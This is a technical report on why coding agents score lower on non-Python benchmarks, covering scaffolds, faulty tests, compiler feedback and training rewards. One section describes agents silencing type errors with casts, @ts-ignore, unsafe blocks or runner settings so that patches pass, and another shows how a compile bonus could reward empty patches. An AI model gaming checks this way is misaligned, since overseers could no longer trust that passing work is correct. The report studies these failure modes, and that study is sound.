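3. Check the tasks for grading faults, and report the gap with and without those that fail the check.
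4. Show how the tasks differ in human difficulty ratings, files changed, repository size and project type. If ratings exist, give the gap within each level.
5. Calculate an interval for the gap itself by resampling whole repositories. With only a handful of repositories in a language, show the result of leaving out each one, since the resampling is unreliable too.
6. Spend extra budget on more tasks from more repositories before running more attempts. Report both the average success rate and the share of tasks solved at least once, because the gap can differ between them.
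7. Run at least two models on the same tasks in the same scaffold, and publish the result of every attempt. Others can then compare the models' gaps with the tasks held fixed.
8. Say how many comparisons were possible and which ones were planned in advance.
9. Limit the claim to the tasks unless they are matched. "Opus 4.5 succeeded 21 points more often on these Python tasks than on these Go tasks, with a 95% interval of 7 to 35" is accurate. "Opus 4.5 is 21 points worse at Go" is not.

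## Tracking the language gap across successive models

In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20 points lower on SWE-bench Multilingual than on SWE-bench Verified. Kabir thought other models might do about equally well on both, and within a year several nearly did. The tasks have stayed the same, so a change in the gap must come from the models, from how developers ran them, or from memorized Python fixes.

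| Model | Date | Verified (%) | Multilingual (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio of failure rates | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 63 | 43 | 20 | 1.5 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 76.2 | 65.0 | 11.2 | 1.5 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 80.9 | 76.2 | 4.7 | 1.2 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 80.0 | 72.0 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | Dec 2025 | 73.1 | 70.2 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.14 |
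| Kimi K2.5 (open) | Jan 2026 | 76.8 | 73.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| GLM-5 (open) | Feb 2026 | 77.8 | 73.3 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| MiniMax M2.5 (open) | Feb 2026 | 80.2 | 74.1 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 80.8 | 77.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | 93.9 | 87.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by June 2026 | 88.6 | 84.4 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.36 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 95.5 | 92.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.59 |
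| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 95 | 86.6 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 1.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 96.0 | 89.5 | 6.5 | 2.6 | 1.04 |

The Claude scores from Opus 4.6 onward come from three system cards that Anthropic published in April, June and July 2026. Ahmad and colleagues collected most of the other scores. Anthropic's tables have no Multilingual scores for later OpenAI and Google models, so another lab may have run that benchmark on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

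Ahmad and colleagues report 80.2% for MiniMax M2.5 on both benchmarks, which would mean it had no language gap. MiniMax, the model's developer, announced 80.2% as the Verified score. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives 74.1% for Multilingual, and with that figure the model has the widest gap of the four open-weight models in the table.

### Three measures of the same gap

If *p*<sub>V</sub> and *p*<sub>M</sub> are a model's resolution rates on Verified and Multilingual, the last three columns are

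$$G = p_V - p_M, \qquad R = \frac{1-p_M}{1-p_V}, \qquad D = \ln\frac{p_V}{1-p_V} - \ln\frac{p_M}{1-p_M}$$

The gap *G* is how many more tasks per hundred the agent solves in Python than in the other language. The ratio *R* compares failures, which matter more to someone who has to finish the tasks the agent can't. The log-odds difference *D* compares the odds of success.

Whether the language gap narrowed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview depends on the measure. The difference in success rates between Python and other languages shrank from 20 percentage points to 6.6. Failure rates fell to about a sixth of their earlier level in Python but only to between a quarter and a fifth in other languages, so the ratio of other-language to Python failure rates rose from 1.5 to 2.1. The log-odds difference stayed at 0.81, because the odds of success were about 2.2 times as high in Python for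 both models.

The log-odds difference, *D*, is probably the best of the three measures for tracking a trend over time. Under the simplest item response model, if Multilingual tasks were harder than Verified tasks by a fixed amount, *D* would stay roughly constant as agents improved, while the percentage-point gap would shrink because scores can't exceed 100%. With *D* fixed at 0.8, a model that scored 80% on Verified would score 64% on Multilingual, one at 95% would score about 89.5%, and one at 99% would score 97.8%. The gap would fall from 16 points to about 1 even though agents' performance in other languages hadn't improved relative to Python.

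The narrowing up to February 2026 was larger than this effect can explain. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's log-odds difference had persisted, Opus 4.6 would have scored about 65% on Multilingual, given its Verified score, but it scored 77.8%. All three measures of the gap fell from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, so the narrowing doesn't depend on the choice of scale. Some of it may come from the scaffold and the cost limit in Kabir's 2025 test.

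All three measures are higher for every later Claude model in the table than for Opus 4.6. The rise to Mythos Preview is only about twice its standard error if the two models' results are treated as independent. Verified is also a poor measure of Python ability in this range. These later models all score above 84%, so each must have passed some of the tasks that OpenAI's audit found faulty. Agents may have fallen behind in other languages again, or they may just have become better at passing faulty Python tests.

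Small models can still have a wide gap. Ahmad and colleagues measured Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open-weight coding model with 30 billion parameters, at 50.0% on Verified and 33.5% on Multilingual. The log-odds difference between the two scores is 0.69, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

### A few bad tests can change the result

Opus 5 fails about 20 of the 500 Verified tasks and 31 or 32 of the 300 Multilingual tasks on an average run. At that level, a handful of impossible tasks can make a large difference to the ratio of failure rates. If no agent can pass a share *b* of a benchmark's tasks, the failure rate on the remaining tasks is

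$$f_{\text{fair}} = \frac{f - b}{1-b}$$

where *f* is the reported failure rate. The highest published scores limit how large *b* can be. Opus 5's 96.0% on Verified leaves at most 4% of those tasks impossible. On Multilingual, the 96.6% that LLM Reference lists for Claude Fable 5.2 leaves at most 3.4%. The table below shows the ratio under several assumptions within those limits.

| Impossible tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 |
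|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 3% of both benchmarks | 1.6 | 3.1 | 7.5 |
| 3% of Multilingual only | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 3% of Verified only | 1.6 | 4.0 | 10.2 |

The assumption hardly matters for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but for Opus 5 the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 10. The log-odds difference has the same weakness because it also depends on the small number of failures. The gap in percentage points is much less sensitive, but it is small whatever the cause when scores are near 100%.

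*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes OpenAI's decision to drop Verified as the most visible case of a wider problem. It calls for every leaderboard to publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset. For the language gap, that would mean removing faulty tasks from both benchmarks using the same rules and recalculating all three measures.

### Scaffolds and safeguards

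Changing the scaffold can move a score by more than the language gap. MiniMax's 80.2% for M2.5 on Verified is the average of four runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The same model scored 79.7% in another scaffold, Droid, and 76.1% in a third, OpenCode. MiniMax also tested Opus 4.6, which scored 78.9% in Droid and 75.9% in OpenCode. Pairing that OpenCode result with Anthropic's own 77.8% on Multilingual would make Opus 4.6 appear 1.9 points better outside Python than in it.

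Running every model in one scaffold avoids this problem. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes one such run, in which the SWE-bench team tested current models with its own simple agent instead of relying on the labs' scores. But that run covered only Python tasks, so it lacks the scores in other languages needed to measure the gap.

Anthropic's two June models show that a model's safeguards, not just its coding ability, can contribute to the language gap. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that route some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scores only half a point lower than Mythos 5 on Verified but 5.6 points lower on Multilingual, so its gap between the two benchmarks is 8.4 points, compared with 3.3 for Mythos 5.

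Replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 on randomly chosen tasks wouldn't easily explain this. Opus 4.8 scores 7.8 points lower than Mythos 5 on Multilingual, so it would have to handle about 72% of the tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Anthropic reports that safeguards interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts. Fable 5 scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5 there, but random replacement at that rate would lower the score by only about 1.1 points. The safeguards may mostly interrupt tasks where the stronger model is especially useful, or changing models halfway through a task may itself lower the score. Multilingual includes database and web servers in C and Go, and fixes to such code may look more like security work than a typical Django fix does. The Multilingual scores also come from different system cards, so the test conditions may have changed.

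### Comparing models with equal Python scores

Models with nearly the same Verified score can be compared directly on Multilingual, without choosing a scale. Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are 0.6 points apart on Verified, but Kimi is 8 points ahead on Multilingual. Four other models score between 80.0% and 80.9% on Verified:

- GPT-5.2 scores 72.0% on Multilingual.
- MiniMax M2.5 scores 74.1%.
- Claude Opus 4.5 scores 76.2%.
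- Claude Opus 4.6 scores 77.8%.

These differences can't come from task difficulty, since every model attempted the same tasks. They could come from scaffolds or inflated Python scores, and a few points could be chance. On the Python-only SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard, which used 57 recent tasks in spring 2026, M2.5 resolved 54.6% and DeepSeek-V3.2 resolved 60.9%, although M2.5 had been 7 points ahead on Verified. If M2.5's Verified score overstates its Python ability, its measured language gap is also too large.

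MiniMax trained M2.5 on over ten languages, including Go, Rust, C++ and Kotlin, in more than 200,000 environments. This was a large change from the Python-only training sets of early 2025, and it may help explain why newer models have smaller gaps. The scores alone can't establish that, because model size, general training data and training methods changed over the same period.

### Fresh tasks in five languages

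The SWE-rebench leaderboard, where Badertdinov and colleagues run models on fresh tasks in a fixed scaffold, now offers a better way to follow the gap. In February 2026, the team removed the 80-step limit and began giving agents the names and signatures of functions that the tests call. The second change matters more for Go, Java and Rust than for Python, because missing names hurt agents' results more in those languages.

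In July 2026, the SWE-rebench leaderboard added Go, Java, Rust and TypeScript. *SWE-rebench-07-2026* (Badertdinov, 2026) contains 111 hard tasks from that month's leaderboard: 25 in Rust, 24 in TypeScript, 21 each in Go and Java, and 20 in Python. According to Daily News' *SWE-rebench Benchmark Releases Multilingual Update for Software Engineering Tasks*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did best, with a pass@1 of 62.9% and a pass@5 of 81.1%.

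The summary also says GLM-5.2 passed tasks in all five languages 39.6% of the time. This is probably a misreading of the share of tasks it solved in all five attempts, because each task is in only one language and 39.6% is 44 of 111 tasks. The other two figures also fit 111 tasks with five attempts each, as 90 tasks solved at least once and 349 successes in 555 attempts.

If so, GLM-5.2 was much less consistent than an earlier version had been on Python tasks:

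| SWE-rebench results | GLM-5, Python, spring 2026 | GLM-5.2, five languages, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 62.8% | 62.9% |
| Solved in at least one of five attempts | 70% | 81% |
| Solved in all five attempts | 53% | 40% |
| Solved in some attempts but not all | 18% | 41% |

Working in more languages may make GLM-5.2 less reliable. Opus 4.5 similarly often failed to repeat its successes in Go in SWE-rebench V2. But GLM-5.2 was also tested on different and perhaps harder tasks. Separating the two explanations would require results by language, and one month's batch is too small for that. With 20 to 25 tasks per language and success rates near 63%, a gap of up to about 29 points between two languages could be due to chance. Detecting a 10-point gap would take roughly 190 tasks per language, or about nine such batches.

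DeepSWE and FrontierCode are also promising, but their published scores are mostly totals across languages. DeepSWE has 113 long tasks written from scratch, which reduces the risk that models have memorized the fixes. *XRepoSkill* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts 34 tasks in Python, 34 in Go, 35 in TypeScript, and 5 each in JavaScript and Rust. It reports how much its method improves results in each language, but not the underlying resolution rates, and it warns against reading much into the smallest groups.

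Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at 74.1% on DeepSWE 1.1. That total is almost no help in measuring the language gap, because the model could have solved every Python task and 63% of the rest, or every task in the other languages and only 14% of the Python tasks. Publishing scores by language for the models already tested would require no new testing and would give a fairly balanced comparison of Python, Go and TypeScript.

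Cognition's FrontierCode has 150 tasks from real pull requests and also grades whether a patch is good enough to merge. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scores 53.4% on FrontierCode's main set, compared with 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified. FrontierCode's tasks are also harder, so the difference doesn't directly measure code quality. Still, an agent that passes most tests in a language may write code that maintainers wouldn't accept.

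### Two large rewrites in Rust

In 2026, engineers also used agents to write far more Rust code than any benchmark task requires. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (July 2026) describes porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, and the port took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude.

GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that one engineer led most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer said the AI cost about $120,000, or roughly 15 cents per line, and estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

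These cases are strong evidence that agents can do substantial work in Rust when experienced engineers direct them, which would have been hard to predict from GPT-5.5's low Rust score on SWE-bench-Live/MultiLang alone. But neither case measures a language gap, because nobody gave the same agents and engineers an equivalent job in Python. Teams are also more likely to write about rewrites that worked than about ones they abandoned.

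A rewrite also differs from fixing a bug in an unfamiliar project. Engineers can check the new program by running the old one and comparing the results. A bug report often leaves the correct behavior unclear, and the agent must find the fault in code it didn't write. To judge the quality of the Rust versions, we would need to know how many bugs they introduced, how much code people had to correct, and how easy the programs are to maintain a year later.

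ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a compiled program without its source code, is a more controlled test. Anthropic excluded 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program did badly on the tests. On the other 166, Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden tests after one long session and 93% after five. Agents can choose the language, so a high score doesn't show that they are good at Rust. The score also counts partial successes, and a program that passes 93% of its tests may still be unusable.

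### Which languages still lag

For the best models, any remaining lag on small, well-tested bug fixes is probably modest. Even if all of Fable 5.2's ten or so failures on SWE-bench Multilingual were in C and C++, it would still have solved about 76% of the 42 C and C++ tasks. The same reasoning applies to Go, Java, Ruby and the other groups of similar size, but not to C++ alone, which has only 12 tasks.

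| Language | Evidence on whether agents lag | How well it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Well below Python on SWE-rebench V2 and Claw-SWE-Bench, but near the top on SWE-bench Pro | Moderately; uncompilable tests and a few hard projects may explain much of it |
| C and C++ | Lowest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but slightly above Python for GPT-5.5 on Claw-SWE-Bench | Poorly, especially for large C++ projects |
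| Rust | First on Claw-SWE-Bench and last on SWE-bench-Live/MultiLang for the same model | No consistent lag |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | JavaScript about level with Python on SWE-rebench V2, but last on SWE-Nexus; no TypeScript tasks solved on LoLBench | Results conflict |
| Java | First or second on several benchmarks, but far behind Python on LoLBench | Little sign of a lag on ordinary bug fixes |
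| Scala and other less common languages | Scala averaged 8.8% on SWE-rebench V2, compared with 24.0% for Python | Poorly; few tasks and many faulty tests |

The evidence of a lag is strongest for Go. All seven models that Badertdinov and colleagues tested on SWE-rebench V2 did badly on Go, and the best, GLM-4.7, succeeded in only 17.2% of attempts. But a single project can account for much of a low Go score. In Kabir's results, excluding the web server Caddy raises Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on Go from 31% to 39%, close to its 43% average across all the languages.

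C++ may well have a larger lag, but the newer benchmarks are poorly suited to finding it. Neither DeepSWE nor the July SWE-rebench tasks include C or C++. Snowflake's private benchmark does include C++, and the best agent solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three attempts. On most of those tasks, the agents could find a working solution but didn't find it every time.

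## Using compiler and type-checker feedback

An agent working in Rust, Java, Go, C++ or TypeScript can have a compiler check its patch before any test runs. The compiler reports names that don't exist, calls with the wrong number of arguments and values of the wrong type. Rust's compiler also rejects code that might use memory after another part of the program has changed or freed it. Each message includes the file and line number, and often an error code.

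In Python, most of these mistakes appear only when the faulty line runs. In the duration library, `re.match` returns `None` for unreadable text, and the function checks for that before it reads `match[1]`. If an agent deletes the check, the module still loads and `parse_duration("90s")` still works. A call such as `parse_duration("soon")` now raises an unintended `TypeError`, but the patch passes if no test uses unreadable text.

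Optional type checkers catch some of these mistakes earlier. A standard called PEP 484 added type annotations to Python, and checkers such as Mypy use them (*Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models*, 2025). If the function began with `def parse_duration(text: str) -> int:`, Mypy would flag the line that reads `match[1]` because `match` may be `None`. But by default Mypy skips the bodies of functions without annotations, so it would miss the mistake in the original library.

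### A TypeScript fix, error by error

*Opera* (2026) records an agent's work on the web apps of the email company Proton. A helper function had to accept any string as a label ID. In simplified form, it might look like this:

```typescript
function getLabelID(labelID: string): MAILBOX_LABEL_IDS | 'custom' {
    const ids = Object.values(MAILBOX_LABEL_IDS);
    if (ids.includes(labelID)) {   // TS2345
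        return labelID;            // TS2322
    }
    return 'custom';
}
```

1. At turn 37, the agent ran `tsc`, the TypeScript compiler, which printed two errors. TS2322 means that the function returns a plain string where it promised a known ID or "custom". TS2345 means that `includes` received a plain string although the list holds only known IDs.
2. At turn 38, the agent edited the return statement, which dealt with TS2322.
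3. It then searched the file that defines the IDs. When it ran `tsc` again, TS2345 was still there.
4. A second model, which reviews the agent's steps, identified the cause and recommended declaring the list as `readonly string[]`.
5. By turn 51, `tsc` reported nothing for this file, although 31 errors remained in others.

The errors were precise, but the last fix changed only a type annotation. Compiling TypeScript to JavaScript removes annotations, so the fix had no effect on how the program runs. Python would run an equivalent function without an error, and Mypy would probably report an error only for the return value, because Python lets code search a list for a value of any type.

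### Easier or harder for agents?

Static type checking should help agents because it reports errors before the program runs and points to a particular line, even one that no test covers. But statically typed languages also give the agent more rules to satisfy and longer builds to wait for, which should make them harder to work in. One mistake can also cause dozens of errors, and a patch that compiles may still be wrong.

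*The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) tested five models on the same 100 contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, a statically typed language with little public code. The agents could see and run all the tests. Success rates were similar across languages, except that Gemma did much worse in OCaml. Token use differed more. The table shows output tokens relative to Python on the same problem for the three open-weight models.

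| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 |

Gemma's Java and Rust figures could easily be due to chance, but all the others are clearly above 1. If compiler errors saved these agents work, the extra rules added more work than the errors saved.

Models' unfamiliarity with some languages explains part of the penalty. A large public code collection that Wu and colleagues cite has about 200 GB each of Python and Java, but only 12 GB of Rust and even less OCaml. Java is therefore the fairest comparison with Python, and its penalty ranges from nothing to about a third. Some of that may come from Java programs being longer.

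A model must be fairly proficient in a language to use even precise compiler errors, as Gemma's trouble with OCaml shows. When it was stuck, 92% of its failed versions didn't compile, and it often reproduced earlier attempts byte for byte. On one problem it repeated this cycle 14 times before it identified the type error, and then its original algorithm passed every test.

Contest problems also build in seconds, so they don't test the effect of long builds. Evidence from ordinary work is weaker. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that while one company used Claude Opus, repairs made up 41.7% of 48 TypeScript commits and 48.4% of 95 Python commits. The difference is smaller than its standard error of about 9 points, and the two languages were probably used for different kinds of work.

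Type checking also misses most bugs. *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (2026) cites an earlier study of human-written JavaScript in which researchers added type annotations to buggy code. TypeScript and a similar checker, Flow, detected only 60 of the 400 bugs.

### Rust-SWE-bench

Rust-SWE-bench, the benchmark in *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents*, shows which compile errors agents make in real repositories. Its tasks were selected from about 80,000 merged pull requests in 87 popular projects. For each task, Cargo, Rust's build tool, uses the package index from the time of the change, so newer dependencies don't break old code. A manual review for vague issues, unreliable tests and leaked solutions reduced the 1,040 candidates with a valid fail-to-pass test to 500 tasks from 34 repositories.

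| Scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) | o4-mini (%) | Cost per task with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 21.2 | 6.8 | $3.81 |
| SWE-agent | 15.0 | 8.2 | $3.48 |
| AutoCodeRover | 9.2 | 6.8 | $1.18 |
| Agentless | 7.2 | 7.8 | $1.47 |
| RustForger | 28.6 | 16.4 | $3.00 |

These models date from early 2025, and the tasks are large. The median fix changes about 40 lines in four files. SWE-agent with the same Claude model resolved 58% of the Rust tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual, which are smaller, so the low rates here are weak evidence about Rust itself.

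OpenHands ran into about three compile errors per task. Across the agents, 43.7% of compile errors came from wrong names, modules or imports, most of which would also fail in Python, but only when the code runs. Another 32.6% came from types and traits (a trait defines what a type can do). The paper lists 13 common errors, the rarest making up 1.2% of the total, and none involve borrowing, the set of rules that makes Rust known for being difficult. Rust's compiler checks borrowing only after names and types are in order, so earlier errors may have hidden some borrowing errors.

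Reproducing the bug was a bigger obstacle. OpenHands with Claude reproduced 55.5% of the issues, and turning off the reproduction step cut its resolution rate by 42%. Misconfigured dependencies caused over half of the failed reproductions, while tests that didn't compile caused only 12%.

RustForger, the paper's own scaffold, addresses this problem with two Rust-specific tools. One creates a small separate Cargo project that imports the original, so the agent can write a test without touching a complicated build. The other records the inputs and outputs of chosen functions while that test runs. On 200 tasks with Claude, RustForger resolved 42 without either tool, 47 with the separate project and 59 with both. Most of the gain therefore came from recording the program as it ran, which provides information a compiler can't.

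### Taking compiler feedback away

Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, measured the effect of compiler feedback more directly. Seven models translated C libraries into Rust and wrote small Rust tools using library functions that had recently changed. In one setting the models got no feedback. In another, a fixed program compiled each attempt and returned the errors, for up to 15 or 20 rounds depending on the task. The third setting also returned errors while the model was still writing. Averaged over models and tasks, the results were:

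| Compiler feedback | Doesn't compile (%) | Passes the tests (%) | Added time per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 26.4 | – |
| After each full attempt | 20.7 | 59.5 | 233 seconds |
| Also during writing | 13.1 | 63.0 | 135 seconds |

Feedback more than doubled the share of correct programs, but the models without it couldn't run anything. The experiment therefore shows how much agents depend on this feedback. An ordinary agent already sees compile errors whenever it runs `cargo test`, so adding a separate compile step would help it much less.

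In all three settings, roughly three quarters of the programs that compiled also passed the tests. With feedback after each attempt, about 20% of all outputs compiled but failed the tests.

Feedback during writing matters most when later code builds on an early mistake. These lines come from one of the paper's examples:

```rust
let tag = &msg[..HEADER_SIZE];
msg.drain(..HEADER_SIZE);
let prio = tag.starts_with("HIGH");
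```

Here `tag` points into the message, the second line deletes that part of the message, and the third line still uses `tag`. The compiler rejects this, and copying the header with `.to_string()` fixes the error. Normally the compiler runs only after the model has finished the file. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues instead fill in the missing end of the program with placeholders, so the standard compiler can check it while the model is still writing. If the compiler finds an error that no continuation could repair, the model receives the error message and starts again.

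This method reported errors a median of 3 lines after their source, compared with 89 lines when the finished file was checked. The average report contained 5.5 errors instead of 13.8. But the smallest model, Qwen 9B, often repeated the same faulty beginning, and its success rate on the library task was lower with the early feedback (41.7%) than without it (48.3%).

### Language servers

A language server is a program that gives code editors definitions, references and error messages. Agents can use one instead of plain text search to find code. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026) tested this use, without the error messages.

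When the task was to find the file to change, using the server instead of text search raised token use by 6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 118% for Sonnet 4.6, but lowered it by 26% for the weaker Haiku 4.5. When the task was to list every call to a function, Opus made no false matches with the server, while about a quarter of its matches with text search were false. The server helped most with common names such as `html`, which also appear in comments and unrelated code.

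Opus did worse at editing when it used the server. It completed all six renaming tasks with text search, 67% of them with a server that returned only locations, and 83% with one that also returned the surrounding lines. The 83% is consistent with one failed task, in which the agent left the old name in a comment. The code would still run, so text search's advantage over the better server may come from strict grading. Six tasks are also too few to draw firm conclusions.

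Language servers need time to load a project. In a small Python project, one server returned a single result instead of 14 when asked for references before it had read the other files. Loading all 19 files took about 15 seconds, and an agent that didn't wait would have missed most of the places to edit.

### Letting the checker limit what the model writes

Type-constrained generation prevents type errors instead of reporting them. After each token, a checker tests whether any continuation could still produce a well-typed program. If not, it rejects the token and the model picks another. Suppose the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires a string. The checker rejects a comma and allows `.toString()`.

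In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) built a checker that enforces type rules while a model writes code in part of TypeScript. They tested it on six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. On two sets of short problems, it reduced compile errors by 75% and 56%. Enforcing only the grammar reduced them by 9% and 5%, since nearly all the errors involved types. Generating code with the type checker took 39% and 52% longer.

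The effect on correct answers was much smaller, an average relative gain of 3.5%, because most programs already compiled. The gain was 37% when the task was to repair code that didn't compile. The remaining compile errors came mostly from models that never finished. One model was blocked from calling a function that didn't exist, switched to `.toString()` and kept adding calls until it ran out of time.

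This method gives the model no explanation and doesn't let it go back to change an earlier line, which the Rust example requires. The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities, which companies with closed models generally don't offer.

### Compilation as a training reward

In training, a compiler can provide a signal even when every attempt at a task fails the tests. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) describes earlier systems that used compiler signals, such as RLTF, which uses each error's message and location. *RLPF* (2026) scores programs on whether they compile, then run, then are correct, and ranks only correct programs by speed. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing the reward on execution wherever possible and using compiler-checked steps as a supplement.

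Even a tiny bonus for compiling can dominate training with GRPO. Suppose all eight attempts at a Rust bug fail the tests, four of them compile, and compiling earns 0.1. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.05, so

$$A_{\text{compiles}} = \frac{0.1-0.05}{0.05} = +1, \qquad A_{\text{fails}} = \frac{0-0.05}{0.05} = -1$$

A bonus of 0.01 would give the same scores, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The original project already compiles, so an empty patch would also score +1, and the agent could learn to change as little as possible. Giving the bonus only when at least one fail-to-pass test passes would prevent this, but it would also remove much of the extra signal.

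Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, rewards each step for reducing the number of errors. Without the terms for finding the right code and editing it safely, the reward at step *t* is

$$r_t = w\,(D_{t-1} - D_t), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = w\,(D_0 - D_T)$$

where *D*<sub>t</sub> is the number of errors after step *t* and *w* is a weight. The sum depends only on the first and last counts, so an agent gains nothing by breaking code and repairing it. It can still lower the count by deleting code or suppressing errors. Zhang proves that the reward is consistent and reproducible, which leaves open whether agents trained on it fix more bugs.

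Compiler messages can also be part of the training text. *Beyond Code Pairs* (2025) removed the results of running programs from its training dialogues but kept the compile errors. The trained model's success in translating Fortran to C++ fell only slightly, from 74.10% to 73.93%. The compile errors may have provided enough feedback, or the rest of the dialogue may have mattered more than either kind of feedback.

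### Silenced errors

An agent can lower the error count by fixing the code or by turning off the check. In TypeScript, the type `any` disables checking for a value, a cast overrides the type the compiler inferred, and a `@ts-ignore` comment hides errors on the next line. Some casts are harmless, such as the one on the return value in `getLabelID`, where the code has just checked that the value is a known ID.

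In Rust, code in an `unsafe` block can use raw pointers, which the compiler doesn't track. If an agent turned `tag` into a raw pointer to get past the borrowing error, the program would compile. But `drain` moves the rest of the message to where the header was, so `tag` would probably point to the wrong text and an urgent message could lose its priority.

*Mid-Harness* (2026) gives an example of suppression. A test run failed with error TS6137, and the agent wasn't allowed to edit the tests. It considered two ways to make the test runner ignore the error. A model that compares possible actions scored the one with a valid setting 9 and the one with an invalid setting 3. Ignoring the error may have been reasonable here, but the setting could hide the same mistake in other files.

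*AgenticTyper* (2026) lets agents suppress errors, but with more safeguards. The agents add types to old JavaScript projects and can mark an error with `@ts-expect-error` and an explanation. After each edit, a script compares the resulting JavaScript with the original and alerts the agent if the program's behavior might have changed.

People take these shortcuts too. *From Logic to Toolchains* (2026), which examined 633 bug-related changes and reports from 16 TypeScript projects, lists `as any` as an example of a type error. The paper doesn't measure how often agents use `as any`.

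Some TypeScript test runners skip type checking. The runner in the TS6137 example, ts-jest, checks types by default, but Vitest and the usual Babel setup for Jest only remove the annotations. An agent can then pass every test with a patch that `tsc` rejects, and a benchmark that grades only with those tests will count the task as resolved. An agent also can't use a compiler to check whether hidden tests will compile against its patch, because it doesn't have those tests.

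### Setting up the loop

The agent should run the cheapest check first and move on only when it passes. For the duration library, the commands could be:

| Check | Rust | TypeScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and types | `cargo check --tests` | `npx tsc --noEmit --incremental` | `mypy .` |
| Tests for the bug | `cargo test parse_duration` | `npx vitest run duration` | `pytest -k duration` |
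| All tests | `cargo test --workspace` | `npm test` | `pytest` |

`cargo check` finds compile errors without producing a program, so it is usually much faster than a build. The scaffold should keep build files between turns so that the compiler can reuse them. RustForger's first build took about 40 seconds, while recompiling for each later trace took about 12.

If the scaffold runs the type checker once before the first edit, it can later hide the errors that already existed. This is safer than showing only errors from the edited file, because changing a function can break its callers in other files. *openJiuwen* (2026) shows new errors automatically after each edit, but first ranks them, removes duplicates and limits the number per file and in total. Errors about missing names and imports should come first, since they often cause the others. The messages shown should keep the compiler's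 usual format, which models have probably seen often in training.

If the agent resubmits code that has already failed, the scaffold should report the earlier failure to the agent instead of compiling the code again. Before accepting the patch, the scaffold should search it for new casts, `any` types, suppression comments, `unsafe` blocks and changes to the checker's settings. A person or a second model can review those lines, and the full test suite should then run on a clean build.

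## Testing what agents trained only on Python do in other languages

A scaffold can show compiler errors to any agent, but an agent trained only on Python has not practiced acting on them. It has never run `cargo test` or had to find the right folder in a JavaScript monorepo. If it fixes Rust bugs much less often than an agent that practiced in Rust, the shortage of training environments in other languages does hold agents back.

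### An experiment with equal budgets

To find out, researchers could take one base model and one teacher, a stronger model that produces the trajectories. They would fine-tune copies of the base model on equal numbers of trajectories from the same scaffold and change only the languages:

| Copy | Training data |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | 40,000 Python trajectories |
| C | 10,000 trajectories each in Python, Go, Java and Rust |
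| D | 40,000 Rust trajectories |

All four copies would then attempt the same Python and Rust tasks. If *a*, *b* and *d* are the Rust resolution rates of copies A, B and D, the share of the possible gain that Python training delivers is

$$\tau = \frac{b-a}{d-a}$$

A value near 1 means practice in Python helps in Rust as much as practice in Rust does, and a value near 0 means it doesn't help at all. Copy C shows how much training on a mixed set improves performance in Rust and whether it lowers performance in Python.

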